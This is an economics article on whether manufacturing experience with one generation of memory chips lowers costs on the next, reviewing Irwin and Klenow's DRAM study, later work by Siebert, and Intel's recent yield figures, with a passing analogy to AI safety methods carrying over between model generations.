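# Does experience with one generation carry over to the next? Evidence from chip manufacturing and AI safety work

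## How chip makers learn, and what a new generation changes

Learning by doing is the fall in a product's unit cost that comes with experience of making it. Economists have studied it since the early 1960s, when Kenneth Arrow worked out a theory of it and Armen Alchian examined it in aircraft production. Computer chips later became a standard example, and they come in generations. A company that has spent years learning to make a memory chip holding 64K (about 65,000) bits must soon start on one holding 256K, and then on one holding a million. Experience can lower the cost of making one chip without making the next one cheaper. Governments care whether experience carries over, because only then does a subsidy that puts a country's firms ahead in one generation give them a lasting lead. Developers of AI models face a similar question about safety. When a new model replaces an old one, some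 of the methods, tools and staff skills that kept the old one safe may still work, and some may need rebuilding.

### From wafer to working chip

Manufacturers make chips on wafers, thin round slices of silicon that each have room for hundreds of copies of the same chip. *How are microchips made?*, a guide from the Belgian research centre imec, describes how they build up the copies in layers. They deposit a thin film on the wafer and coat it with a chemical that reacts to light. A machine shines ultraviolet light through a photomask, a stencil of the circuit pattern, to transfer the pattern to the coating. Etching removes the film wherever the coating no longer covers it. The manufacturers then add impurities to chosen areas so that these conduct electricity as a transistor requires. They repeat the cycle hundreds of times, first for the transistors and then for the metal paths that connect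 them.

A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, which must line up to within nanometres (billionths of a metre), according to *How microchips are made* by ASML, the Dutch company that builds the light-projecting machines. One speck of dust can ruin a chip, so most factories allow no more than ten particles of 100 to 200 nanometres per cubic metre of air, and none larger. When the layers are complete, the manufacturer tests each chip on the wafer for defects, cuts the wafer into single chips (called dies), and packages the ones that passed.

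Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, write that as many as 90% of chips can be flawed early in a product's life, and that the failure rate can later drop below 10%. A simple model shows what that takes. Suppose defects land on the wafer at random and a single one is enough to kill a chip. Then

yield = e^(−D × A)

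where D is the number of defects per square centimetre, A is the area of the chip and e is about 2.718. For a chip of one square centimetre, 2.3 defects per square centimetre leave a yield of 10%, while 0.1 leave a yield of 90%. The factory has to get rid of about 95% of its defects to make that climb. The reward is large, because processing a wafer costs roughly the same however many of its chips work: going from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of a working chip to a ninth. Irwin and Klenow cite an OECD estimate that yield accounted for roughly 80% of the cost of making a 64K memory chip in 1982.

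Intel's 18A process, which entered volume production in 2025, is a recent example of such a climb, and of how uncertain public yield figures are. *Intel's 'Hail Mary' manufacturing push meets harsh reality*, a Reuters story carried by Calcalist, cites people briefed on Intel's test data who said that around 5% of the laptop chips made on 18A in late 2024 met Intel's specifications, and around 10% by the following summer. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, disputed both numbers but gave no others. Reuters's sources also said the chips had about three times as many defects as high-volume production allows, which is roughly consistent with the 10% figure. Intel used to want a yield above 50% before it raised output, and in the random-defect model, tripling the defects cubes the yield, which would turn 50% into about 12%.

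Shilov (2026) reported in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* that the yield figure was 70% by November 2026. According to a Chinese account, 快科技's *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70% 符合全新制程爬坡阶段预期* (2026), Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, did not say whether he meant chips that pass basic electrical tests, chips that also reach their performance targets, or chips that Intel can sell. One of Reuters' sources had already warned that Intel could claim a higher number by counting chips that missed some targets. Yields almost certainly rose, but some of the increase from 10% to 70% may come from a change in what Intel counted.

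### The learning curve

Yields rise because people find out what is going wrong. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, describe engineers who spot small process variations that their training never covered, and production staff who try out changes as they work. Each run of wafers also provides measurements for tuning the next. Irwin and Klenow acknowledge in a footnote that learning may require monitoring by managers as well as experience, and *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* argues that the learning comes from deliberate work on yields.

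Economists nonetheless usually measure experience by cumulative output, meaning everything a firm has produced so far, because output is what they can count. The standard formula is

cost = a × E^b

where E is experience, a is the cost of the first unit, and b is a negative number that sets how fast cost falls. Doubling E multiplies the cost by 2^b, wherever on the curve the firm happens to be. The learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time experience doubles, is therefore 1 − 2^b.

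If b = −0.32, 2^b is about 0.80 and the learning rate is about 20%. A chip that costs 100 when the firm has made a million of them costs 80 at two million and 64 at four million. Each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by the same percentage, but the first saving of 20 took one million more chips and the next saving of 16 took two million more. Halving the original cost takes a total of almost nine million chips. Costs fall fastest at the start of a product's life, and a new generation returns the manufacturer to that stage unless some experience carries over.

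### What a new generation changes

The main change in a new generation is finer patterning. Goldberg and colleagues note that a 30% cut in line width roughly doubles the number of transistors in a given area (0.7 × 0.7 is about a half), but brings higher costs and more potential for defects at first. A particle too small to harm the old pattern may break the new one.

The photomasks change as well, since each carries the pattern for a particular design. If the new chip needs more masks, each extra one adds rounds of lithography, etching and deposition, and each round is another chance to spoil the chip. Some of the machines are also new. Chip makers print the smallest features with the latest equipment but, as ASML explains, they use older systems for the layers with the largest features, so a new production line may contain a good deal of familiar technology. The company can partly choose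 how much to change at once. Intel introduced a new transistor design and a new way of delivering power to the chip together in 18A, and three of Reuters' sources said that this added to the manufacturing risk.

The company does keep many of its engineers, its clean-room discipline, and its methods for finding out why chips fail. A chapter on yield in an industry roadmap, hosted online by the Semiconductor Industry Association (2018), lists the skills behind a fast rise in yield: modelling yield and setting a budget for defects, detecting and identifying defects, learning from them, and keeping contamination away from the wafer. It describes these skills as common to all process technologies.

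In the 1980s people drew opposite conclusions from these facts, and Irwin and Klenow quote both sides. A US government working group argued in 1987 that experience with a "technology driver", a high-volume product such as a memory chip, could give another chip higher starting yields, faster improvement and often higher final yields. Yui Kimura, in a 1988 study of the Japanese industry, thought that learning tended to be specific to a product. He wrote that each device needs its own fabrication process and photomasks, and that improving the masks often raises the yield substantially.

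The disagreement is about what ruins most chips in the early months. A manufacturer that has already dealt with dust and badly tuned machines starts well ahead if those are the main causes, but its early yields will be about as low as everyone else's if most failures come from faults in the new masks and the new transistor. Engineering knowledge alone isn't enough to determine the proportions, which can differ between generations.

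Intel's record is mixed. Despite its decades of practice, early yields on 18A were very poor. On the successor process, 14A, Zinsner said in August 2026 that Intel was reducing defects faster than on any earlier process, and that it had not seen such performance since its 22-nanometre process of the early 2010s. Carry-over from 18A might be part of the reason, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*, inspection equipment has improved, so what Intel counts as a defect today may differ from what it counted 16 years ago. 14A was also still about two years from mass production. Even a perfect defect count could not separate the effect of experience from that of better tools or a less risky design.

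### The carry-over weight

To put a number on carry-over, economists let old output count towards experience on the new chip at a discount:

E = new chips made so far + r × old chips made so far

The carry-over weight r is how much a firm learns about making the new generation from producing one old chip, relative to producing one new chip. If r = 0.1, 100 old chips count as much as 10 new ones. At r = 0 the firm starts the new generation with no useful experience, and at r = 1 an old chip teaches as much as a new one. Economists usually call this effect an intergenerational spillover, but "carry-over" avoids confusion with the ordinary sense of spillover, which is learning that passes from one firm to another.

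Even a small r can give a firm a large early cost advantage if it has made many old chips, but the advantage shrinks as new production accumulates. Suppose a firm that has made 100 million old chips, with r = 0.1, competes with a newcomer on the learning curve above (b = −0.32). When each has made one million new chips, the first firm has experience equivalent to 11 million new chips, compared with the newcomer's one million, and its unit cost is less than half the newcomer's. When each has made 100 million new chips, the comparison is 110 million to 100 million, and the advantage is only 3%. With r = 0.001, the old chips would count as only 100,000 new ones, and the advantage would be about 3% even when each had made one million new chips.

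The formula simplifies in two ways. Irwin and Klenow count only experience with the immediately preceding generation, so work on a 4K chip can help with the 16K chip but adds nothing directly to the 64K. Using a single r also treats old and new experience as interchangeable at a fixed rate. If old knowledge helped a factory only in its first months, no single value of r would describe it well.

### Inferring costs from prices

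Estimating r would be fairly easy if firms published what they spent on each chip in each quarter, but they do not. Irwin and Klenow's study of seven generations of memory chips sold between 1974 and 1992 used average selling prices and the number of chips each firm shipped, because they had no cost data. Many earlier researchers used price as a stand-in for cost. The industry's most repeated learning rate, 28%, comes from a 1979 US Commerce Department report that compared average prices from 1964 to 1975 with cumulative output.

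Price is a poor measure of production cost because profit margins change. The first company to sell a new memory chip can charge a high price because it has no competitors, but it may later face as many as 20. The price would then fall steeply even without any learning.

Irwin and Klenow use market shares to strip the margin out. They assume that firms sell an identical chip at one market price, and that each chooses how many to make in light of what its rivals make. For a firm that maximises profit, it follows that

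cost = price × (1 − market share ÷ elasticity)

where the elasticity is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. Their central value is 1.8. At a price of $10, a firm with 18% of the market has an inferred cost of $9, and a firm with 36% has an inferred cost of $8. A big share counts as a sign of low cost.

Learning complicates even this. A firm on a steep learning curve has reason to sell cheaply now, possibly at a loss, because each chip it makes lowers the cost of later ones. The cost in the formula is therefore today's cost minus the value of those future savings, and separating the two requires further assumptions about what the firm expects. Goldberg and colleagues also infer costs from prices, for companies that make chips under contract, and warn that such estimates can be sensitive to the modelling assumptions.

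The weight r is harder to estimate than the learning rate. As the example of the two firms showed, carry-over has its largest effect in the first months of a generation. Few firms are selling then, so the most informative observations are scarce. Margins are also at their widest, so the costs inferred from those observations depend most heavily on the model. Estimates of r therefore usually have a large standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample of data to another. For instance, an estimate of r = 0.3 with a standard error of 0.2 is compatible with both no carry-over and a weight of 0.7.

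Firms' costs also differ for reasons unrelated to output. Economists handle these differences with a firm fixed effect, a constant for each firm that absorbs whatever makes its costs permanently higher or lower than those of other firms, such as research it did before production began. Without it, the low costs of a well-run firm could be mistaken for the result of experience. But the fixed effect can also absorb some of what economists are trying to measure. If a company brings the same good clean-room practice to every generation, that advantage may end up in its fixed effect, and the estimate of r will be too low.

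## Irwin and Klenow on seven generations of memory chips, 1974 to 1992

In the mid-1980s American officials feared that Japan's lead in DRAM (dynamic random access memory), the standard working memory of computers, would become permanent. In *Defense Semiconductor Dependency* (1987), the Defense Science Board told the Pentagon that DRAMs were the hardest chips to make competitively and that their development set the pace for all semiconductor technology. The board argued that production of microprocessors and other kinds of memory would very likely follow DRAMs abroad, because they built on DRAM technology. By its count, US merchant firms (which sell chips on the open market) had gone from nearly all of the most advanced DRAM business to less than 5% in little more than a decade.

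Webre (1987), in *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech*, a Congressional Budget Office study, gave two reasons why DRAMs might be good chips to learn on. Their design is simple, since a 256K DRAM is mostly one memory cell repeated 256,000 times, so faults are easy to spot. Firms also make them by the million, which gives them many mistakes to learn from. But Webre pointed out that manufacturers had also learned on other memory chips, including EPROMs (which keep their data without power), and that many US firms still made those.

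The fear influenced policy. Sematech, the research consortium that Webre was assessing, hoped for about $600 million of federal money over six years. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996) describes how the United States got Japan to agree in 1986 to stop "dumping" chips at unfairly low prices and to help foreign firms win 20% of its home market. A year later President Reagan put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese imports because he judged that Japan had not complied.

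Japanese firms had about two-thirds of the 64K DRAM market from 1979 to 1986, and over 80% of the smaller 256K market from 1982 to 1986. This looks like a lead that carried over, but other lasting advantages could have produced the same pattern without any carry-over. Irwin, in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (1996), mentions easier access to bank finance in Japan, and quality problems and slow adoption of new process technology in the United States.

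The "technology driver" argument claimed that making one generation of DRAM lowers the cost of both the next generation and quite different chips. Irwin and Klenow tested only the claim about the next generation. They also noted that carry-over gives a country a lasting lead only if the experience stays inside its firms. Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman, who had simulated the 16K market, thought that the basic innovations between memory generations were hard for a firm to keep to itself.

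### Reading a firm's cost from its market share

Dataquest, a consultancy in San Jose, recorded the prices and shipments by quarter for 32 merchant firms, about 18 of which made each chip. The seven generations are the 4K, 16K, 64K, 256K, 1M, 4M and 16M DRAMs, each with four times the capacity of the one before. Irwin and Klenow treated a 5-volt version of the 16K chip as a separate product, so their tables have eight rows. They used shipments to measure production, which they thought caused little distortion because few firms would want to hold stocks of a product whose price was falling so fast.

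Irwin and Klenow used the Cournot model to infer costs from prices. In the model, each firm takes its rivals' output as given and raises its own until one more chip would bring in only as much as it costs to make.

Suppose customers buy a million chips a quarter at $10, and purchases rise by 1.8% when the price falls by 1%. The price has to drop by about 5.6 cents for customers to buy another 10,000 chips (1% more). A firm that ships 180,000 chips would take in about $100,000 from selling those extra chips but lose about $10,000 on the chips it was selling anyway, so each extra chip brings in about $9. If the firm has chosen not to make more, its cost for one more chip must be about $9 too. A firm shipping 360,000 chips would lose $20,000 on its existing sales, so its cost must be about $8. The formula in the previous section comes from this reasoning.

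The correction can be large. Under the same assumptions, a monopolist charges 2.25 times its cost, while 20 firms of equal size charge about 3% above theirs, so the price would fall by more than half as competitors arrived, even if nobody learned anything. Yet when Irwin and Klenow ran the older kind of regression, of price on the whole industry's cumulative output, they got learning rates between 16% and 24%, similar to their own. They explain that the older method makes two errors in opposite directions. It overstates learning by counting shrinking margins as lower costs, and understates it by crediting every firm with all of its rivals' experience.

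The Cournot formula fails when factories are full, because scarcity may push a chip's price far above its cost, and the formula would then overestimate that cost. The Semiconductor Industry Association put the use of wafer-processing capacity at between 43% and 78% for 1978 to 1992, which suggests that this was rarely a problem. Kenneth Flamm, an economist who had studied the industry closely, was confident that DRAM makers had reached full capacity only from mid-1988 to mid-1989. Siebert (2000), in *Multiproduct Firms, Learning by Doing and Price-Cost Margins*, found that DRAM makers' behaviour fitted the Cournot model once he allowed for firms that sell several products.

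The formula gives today's cost minus the value of future savings. Irwin and Klenow first tried to separate the two, using variables such as exchange rates and computer output as proxies for firms' expectations. This gave reasonably precise learning rates but imprecise estimates of how much firms learned from one another. For the 256K chip, a firm appeared to learn more than twice as much from one chip made by a rival as from one of its own, with a standard error larger than the estimate. They then assumed that the net cost, after subtracting future savings, itself follows the learning curve. This gave much more precise estimates, which they used to test for carry-over. They warn that if the first model was right, the second understates the learning rate and overstates how much firms learn from one another. It would probably overstate carry-over too, because net cost falls more slowly at first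 than today's cost does, and experience carried over from an earlier generation also flattens the start of the learning curve.

### Whose chips count as experience

In the main regressions, a firm's experience was its own cumulative output plus a fraction of every other firm's, with separate fractions for domestic and foreign rivals. The learning rate averaged 20%, ranging from 14% for the 5-volt 16K chip to 29% for the ordinary 16K chip. The fractions averaged 0.28 for domestic rivals and 0.32 for foreign ones, so a firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from another firm making one. Rivals' output could still account for more of a firm's total experience than its own output did, because rivals together had usually made well over three times as many chips. Changing the assumed responsiveness of buyers to price from 1.8 to 1.4 or 2.2 moved the average learning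 rate by less than half a percentage point.

Firms learned about as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones, and Japanese firms did not learn noticeably faster than others. This weakened the case for subsidising domestic firms, because part of the benefit would go to their foreign competitors.

To test for carry-over, Irwin and Klenow added the previous generation:

E = (own new chips + w × rivals' new chips) + r × (own old chips + w × rivals' old chips)

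Here w is the weight on a rival's chip, now the same for domestic and foreign rivals, and r is the carry-over weight. The second bracket includes the rivals' old chips, so a firm that never made the previous generation still gains some experience from those that did. A firm that did make it has an advantage over a newcomer only from the part of the old experience that rivals do not share. When w is high, this advantage can be modest even if r is large.

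### Carry-over, one generation at a time

Irwin and Klenow could estimate r for every product except the 4K chip, which had no predecessor in their data. In the table, b is the exponent of the learning curve, so a more negative b means faster learning. The first b column comes from their main regressions, which leave out earlier generations.

| New chip | Previous chip | Carry-over weight r (standard error) | b without carry-over | b with carry-over | Observations |
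|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 4K | 0.362 (0.098) | −0.488 | −0.848 | 489 |
| 16K, 5-volt | 16K | −0.0006 (0.0002) | −0.217 | −0.206 | 118 |
| 64K | 16K | 0.313 (0.195) | −0.375 | −0.395 | 623 |
| 256K | 64K | 0.000 (0.0001) | −0.314 | −0.314 | 593 |
| 1M | 256K | 0.128 (0.061) | −0.293 | −0.619 | 399 |
| 4M | 1M | 0.000 (0.000) | −0.299 | −0.293 | 199 |
| 16M | 4M | 0.000 (0.000) | −0.251 | −0.303 | 47 |

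The evidence of carry-over is clearest for the 16K chip. Each 4K chip a firm had made gave it about as much experience with the 16K as making 0.36 of a 16K chip, an estimate 3.7 standard errors above zero. But rivals' output counted an estimated 0.655 as much as a firm's own, the highest weight of the seven generations, so a newcomer gained about 0.24 of a chip's experience from each 4K chip that another firm had made.

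For the 5-volt version of the 16K chip, the estimate is practically zero and slightly negative, which would mean that experience with the ordinary 16K raised costs by a trivial amount. This is surprising because the two chips have the same capacity, so this seemed the easiest place to find carry-over. Perhaps the redesign changed the process more than the unchanged capacity suggests, or perhaps 118 observations of a product that sold alongside its predecessor are too few to tell.

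For the 64K chip, r is 0.313, almost as high as for the 16K, but the standard error is 0.195. The data are compatible with values from slightly below zero to about 0.7, so this estimate is not evidence for or against carry-over.

The estimated weight for the 256K chip is zero, with a tiny standard error. The weight for the 1M chip is 0.128, just over two standard errors from zero, with a plausible range of about 0.01 to 0.25. The weights for the 4M and 16M chips are zero to three decimal places.

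In the body of the paper, Irwin and Klenow write that r is statistically significant in five of the seven cases but economically significant in only two. A result is statistically significant when it would be unlikely if the true value were zero, so even a very small estimate can qualify if its standard error is smaller still. The five are the 16K, its 5-volt version, the 1M, the 4M and the 16M. In three of them, r is so close to zero that it has no practical effect. For instance, a weight of 0.0004 would appear in the table as 0.000. A firm that had made 100 million old chips would then start with the equivalent of 40,000 new ones, a total it would soon pass.

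In their abstract, Irwin and Klenow call carry-over "marginally significant in only two of seven DRAM generations". These are the 16K and the 1M, which are also the generations with an effect large enough to matter. "Marginally" suits the 1M result but understates the significance of the 16K result, at least if the reported standard error is right. Both counts exclude the 64K chip because its estimate, though large, is too imprecise.

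### Why some of the zeros are so precise

The standard error of 0.0001 for the 256K chip is probably due largely to the chip's launch price, so it is probably weaker evidence against carry-over than it looks. Siebert (2010), in *Learning-by-Doing and Cannibalization Effects at Multi-Vintage Firms*, also used Dataquest figures, and reports that the price of a 256K DRAM ranged from $196 down to $1.27 over its life. Even if falling margins cut the price by more than half, a learning curve with b = −0.314 needs around 20 doublings of experience to explain the rest. That is about a millionfold increase, so a curve that ends at a billion chips must start at about a thousand.

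The regression can match the steep early fall in price only by setting r almost to zero. If a firm began with the equivalent of a million chips, it would have only ten doublings left before it reached a billion, and the model would predict much too small a fall. But the early price of $196 may have had little to do with production cost. Firms often sell the first few chips of a generation as samples, to customers who will pay a great deal to design a product around them. If that happened here, the near-zero estimate of r partly reflects how firms priced their samples, and the small standard error makes it look more certain than it is.

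The results for the 16M chip are another sign that the standard errors are too small. With r at zero, the carry-over regression differs from the main one only in giving foreign and domestic rivals a common weight. The estimate of b is identical in the two regressions for the 256K chip, but for the 16M chip it moves from −0.251 to −0.303, a shift of at least four standard errors, even though the two weights on rivals were already close in the main regression.

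### A head start makes the learning curve steeper

Adding old output to the regression changes b sharply in the two rows with an effect of practical size. The learning rate rises from 29% to 44% for the 16K chip and from 18% to 35% for the 1M chip. In the other rows b hardly changes, apart from a smaller shift at 16M.

Assuming that experience carries over from the previous generation raises the estimated learning rate, because the firm's experience then grows by a smaller proportion. Suppose a firm's cost falls by 80% while its output of a new chip goes from one million to 100 million. If it had no earlier experience, its experience has grown a hundredfold, or 6.6 doublings, and the learning rate must be about 22%. If it started with experience equivalent to ten million chips from the previous generation, its experience has grown only tenfold, from 11 million to 110 million, or 3.3 doublings.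 The same fall in cost is then spread over half as many doublings, so the fall per doubling is twice as large in logarithms, and the learning rate must be about 38%.

The regression therefore has to estimate r and b together, and a large head start with fast learning can fit much of the data about as well as no head start with ordinary learning. The two cases differ in the shape of the cost curve. With a head start, cost falls slowly at first, because the early new chips add little to what the firm already knows, and faster later. Anything else that kept the price up early in a generation and let it drop later would look like carry-over.

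Learning rates of 44% and 35% are high compared with the industry's commonly quoted figure of 28% and the study's own estimates for other chips, but they are not impossible. Flamm had estimated 36% for the 1M chip from one year of data on the six largest producers, although some of his other coefficients were statistically insignificant. Ordinary estimates may also be too low because they ignore what firms knew at the start.

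The 1M result is still weak, as another of Irwin and Klenow's checks shows. They reran the main regressions with a time trend, which allows costs to fall by a fixed percentage each quarter however many chips a firm makes. For the 1M chip, the trend accounted for almost all of the fall in cost, at about 9% a quarter, and the learning rate dropped from 18.4% to 1.3%. A steady fall over time bends the learning curve much as a head start does. Cumulative output may double in a single quarter at launch but take a year or more to double for a mature chip, so cost falls less between early doublings than between later ones.

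The time trend explains the 1M data better than carry-over does. The main regression accounts for 76% of the variation, the version with carry-over for 87%, and the version with the trend for 92%. For the 16K chip, carry-over explains more than the trend does, with 90% in the main regression, 92% with the trend and 95% with carry-over. The study reports no regression with both, but on this comparison the carry-over result is much more robust for the 16K chip than for the 1M chip.

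The trend check also gave strange results for the 4M chip, with a learning rate of 31.5% and costs that would have risen by about 17% a quarter without learning. Cumulative output and time both increase every quarter, so their effects are hard to separate within one generation. Irwin and Klenow considered the check broadly reassuring because the average learning rate across all the chips stayed at 18%.

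Market events add to the doubt about the 1M chip. Firms launched it in 1985, and the 1986 trade agreement led the Japanese government to press its producers to cut output. DRAM prices then soared as demand from computer makers recovered. Irwin and Klenow estimate that the agreement was equivalent to raising Japanese producers' costs by about 25% for the 64K and 256K chips, and by much less for the 1M, which was only just entering production. But the one year Flamm was sure factories were full, 1988 to 1989, fell in the middle of the 1M chip's growth. In the Cournot model, high prices that year would look like high costs, so the learning curve would appear flat at first and steep afterwards. The carry-over regression may have picked up some of this distortion.

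### Firms that entered and left

Besides running regressions, Irwin and Klenow looked at which firms entered and left the market. When the industry moved from the 16K to the 64K chip, seven firms without DRAM production experience entered and five firms left. In the move from 64K to 256K, four entered and three left. If experience with the old chip had been a great advantage, fewer newcomers should have entered and fewer experienced firms should have left.

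The evidence from entrants matters most for the 64K chip, where the regression was very imprecise. Seven entrants succeeded, which makes a weight around 0.7, near the top of the plausible range, hard to believe. But their success is consistent with either zero or a modest weight, because an entrant can survive with somewhat higher costs and, under the learning curve, a veteran's early advantage shrinks as the newcomer's output grows.

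Entrants could also obtain experience without making the old chip. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, Samsung acquired technology from the American firm Micron in 1984 and developed a 64K DRAM in six months. Japan's state-owned telephone company, NTT, passed designs and production methods for the 64K and 256K chips to other firms. Such transfers suggest that what firms learned on earlier chips was useful, and that other firms could buy some of it. The entry figures are better evidence that old experience gave incumbents no lasting private advantage than that it was worthless.

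Siebert and Zulehner (2009), in *The impact of market demand and innovation on market structure*, studied entry into DRAMs over a longer series of generations. They found that a firm's lasting productivity, which they attribute to factors such as management, technical ability and organisation, explains its survival better than how early it entered a generation. Early entrants can move down the learning curve before their rivals, so this result also suggests that accumulated output is not the main source of a lasting lead. However, it raises a further question about the regressions: whether this lasting productivity is itself partly a product of earlier generations.

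### What the data leave out

A company's fixed effect, the constant for its lasting cost advantages, might absorb part of what it learned on one generation. Irwin and Klenow reply that adjacent generations overlapped a good deal. A firm was still making 64K chips when it started on the 256K, so its experience with the old chip kept growing during the life of the new one, and a constant cannot absorb that growth. The overlap was certainly large, since by Siebert's count 16 of the 23 makers of the 256K chip also made both the 64K and the 1M.

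The reply works for experience that the old chip's output measures, but not for skills that a firm already had when the new generation began and that lowered its costs throughout, such as better ways of finding defects. Their effect on cost would be nearly constant, so it would go into the fixed effect, and the estimate of r would be too low. The overlap creates another problem. The old chips that a firm makes late in a generation come from a mature process with high yields, so the firm probably learns much less from them than from the early ones, but the formula gives each old chip the same weight.

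Firms that drop out could also bias the estimates. Those with high costs for reasons the data do not record are more likely to leave, and the survivors could make experience look more or less valuable than it was. Irwin and Klenow repeated the estimates using only firms that made both the current chip and the previous one, and got virtually identical results. This addresses one kind of selection, but it also removes newcomers, so it compares firms with more earlier experience to firms with less, not to firms with none.

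Irwin and Klenow also had no data on individual factories, and people in the industry disagreed about whether learning stays in the plant. Yui Kimura thought yields often depended on conditions in a particular factory as well as the product. But IBM engineers reported that their plants in Sindelfingen in Germany and Burlington in the United States regularly compared what was ruining their 64K chips, and that a breakthrough at one soon reached the other. Siebert and Zulehner write that firms need new plants with different equipment to introduce a new DRAM generation. If much of the know-how stays with a plant, carry-over will depend on whether a firm moves its people and methods to the new one, and r is an average over firms that did this well and firms that did it badly.

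The analysis also omits research spending. The fixed effects can account for research a firm did before it started production, but not for research it did afterwards. If a firm raised its research budget while its output was growing, any gains from that research would look like learning from production, so some of the learning rate may come from research instead.

Dataquest's figures for merchant firms exclude "captive" producers such as IBM, which make chips for their own products. Irwin describes IBM as by far the largest semiconductor producer in the world in the mid-1980s, with output reputedly almost 25% above that of NEC, the next largest. Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992) still ranked it first among DRAM producers. Webre estimates that captive producers made between a quarter and a third of all US chips. Excluding them understates the industry's total experience. The more serious problem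 is the loss of IBM, which made DRAMs generation after generation and had perhaps the best record of passing yield improvements around internally. If carry-over was strongest in large firms with stable staff and several plants, the sample leaves out a prime example.

The evidence is thinnest for the 16M chip. Its 47 observations come from only six quarters, since the chip appeared in 1991 and the data end in 1992. Those early quarters matter most for carry-over, but costs inferred from them are the least reliable. The estimate of zero carry-over for this chip depends on very early prices, much as the 256K estimate does, and deserves less weight than the results for chips whose data cover most of their lives.

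### Would a lead last?

Irwin and Klenow concluded that Japan's support for its chip industry was unlikely to have changed production and trade permanently. A DRAM generation lasts three to five years, so if little of what a firm learns on one generation helps with the next, a subsidy gives the firm an advantage for a few years at most. They also thought their results weakened the case for learning by doing as a source of long-run economic growth, because such growth requires experience with today's products to help with tomorrow's.

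Later events went the way they expected. Japan's share of the DRAM market fell from about 75% in 1986 to 48.5% in 1996 by Siebert's figures. The Globalist's *Memory Loss* later listed Samsung as the world's largest producer, followed by Micron and Hynix, another Korean firm. Most US merchant firms had abandoned DRAMs in the mid-1980s, and Irwin credits the American recovery to their move into microprocessors and chips designed for specific uses. This counts against the broader "technology driver" claim, which implied that firms without DRAMs would fall behind in other chips too. The test is imperfect, since Texas Instruments and Micron stayed in the market and IBM kept making DRAMs for itself. The study's data do not show whether DRAM experience helps with other kinds of chip, and they do not cover contract manufacturers such as those that Goldberg and colleagues examine.

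A low r doesn't rule out other ways for one generation to help with the next, such as profit. Irwin cites reports that Japanese producers earned $1.2 billion on 1M DRAMs in 1988 alone, which they could put into research on later chips. Profits also helped Samsung rise. When Toshiba and other leaders moved on to newer memory in 1987 and 1988, the older 256K chip ran short. Samsung chose to concentrate on it and, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, made a net profit of 320 billion won in a single year, which paid for a rapid expansion.

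## Siebert on DRAMs and Gruber on EPROMs

Two later economists found more carry-over in memory chips than Irwin and Klenow had. Ralph Siebert studied the 256K DRAM, for which Irwin and Klenow had put the carry-over weight at zero. He estimated that each doubling of a firm's experience with the 64K chip cut the cost of its 256K chips by 12.7%. Harald Gruber studied EPROMs and concluded that learning from one generation to the next was pervasive. Siebert's result is easier to examine because, like Irwin and Klenow, he used Dataquest's quarterly figures and studied the step from the 64K to the 256K chip.

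### Competing with one's own chips

Siebert's 2010 paper mainly set out to show that economists underestimate learning when they treat a firm as if it sold only one generation, and carry-over was a secondary subject. All 23 makers of the 256K chip also sold the 64K, the 1M or both.

Learning gives a firm a reason to make more 256K chips than would maximise today's profit. But if the firm also sells 64K chips, each extra 256K chip reduces demand for the 64K chips and pushes down their price. This effect, called cannibalisation, is a reason to hold output back. An economist who ignores it will take the firm's cautious expansion as evidence that it had little to gain from learning.

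To correct for this, Siebert first estimated how the price of each generation responds to output. When the industry sold another million 256K chips in a quarter, the price of the 256K fell by about 30 cents, that of the 64K by 34 cents and that of the 1M by 27 cents. A firm's inferred cost for one more 256K chip is then

cost = price − 0.30 × (its 256K sales) − 0.34 × (its 64K sales) − 0.27 × (its 1M sales)

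with sales in millions of chips a quarter. As in Irwin and Klenow's formula, this is today's cost minus the value of future savings. The average firm in Siebert's data sold about 2.6 million 256K chips a quarter, 1.4 million 64K chips and 2.6 million 1M chips. At a price of $10, its inferred cost is about $9.20 if the economist counts only the 256K chips, and about $8 if he counts all three.

Siebert used 611 observations and estimated a learning rate of 20.9% for the 256K chip when he included all three generations and 11.7% when he included only one. When he re-estimated both rates on 1,000 random samples of his data, the difference was significant only at about the 10% level, so the evidence that cannibalisation hides learning is at most suggestive.

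His price equations also have some odd features. In all three, the previous generation's output lowers a chip's price by more than the chip's own output does. Another million 64K chips takes 54 cents off the price of a 256K chip, while another million 256K chips takes off 30 cents. This is hard to believe, since a 64K chip holds a quarter as much data. The equations also imply that chip prices fall when world electronics production grows, although growth should raise the demand for chips. The equations probably show this because electronics production rose in the same years that chip prices fell.

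The equations are linear, so a given change in output moves the price by the same number of cents whether a chip costs $196 or $2. For a firm with the average sales above, the inferred cost would be negative whenever the price was below about $2, and the 256K's price went as low as $1.27. A negative cost could make sense early in a chip's life, when the future savings are large, but not near the end.

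Zulehner (2001), in *Essays in Empirical Industrial Economics*, also used Dataquest's figures but fitted logarithmic price equations, and she found hardly any cannibalisation. She estimated six effects of neighbouring generations on the prices of the 64K, 256K and 1M chips. Only one was statistically significant, and it had the wrong sign for cannibalisation. More 64K chips were associated with a slightly higher 256K price. Whether DRAM makers had much reason to hold back output seems to depend on the shape of curve the economist chooses.

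### What experience with the 64K chip was worth

Siebert's cost equation has a separate learning rate for each of four kinds of experience. It also includes a constant for each firm, the firm's current output, a time trend, and the prices of silicon, labour and energy.

| Experience | Exponent (standard error) | Change in the cost of a 256K chip when experience doubles |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own 256K chips | −0.341 (0.123) | −20.9% |
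| Rivals' 256K chips | +0.047 (0.009) | about +3% |
| The firm's own 64K chips | −0.196 (0.116) | −12.7% |
| Rivals' 64K chips | −0.187 (0.011) | −12.2% |

The estimate for a firm's own 64K chips is 1.7 standard errors from zero, so it is significant only at the 10% level. The data are compatible with anything from a slight rise in cost to a fall of about 25% per doubling. Siebert also estimated a version of the model that leaves out cannibalisation, which he thinks is wrong. The rate was almost the same, at 12.2%, but the standard error was a third smaller, so that version gives stronger evidence for carry-over.

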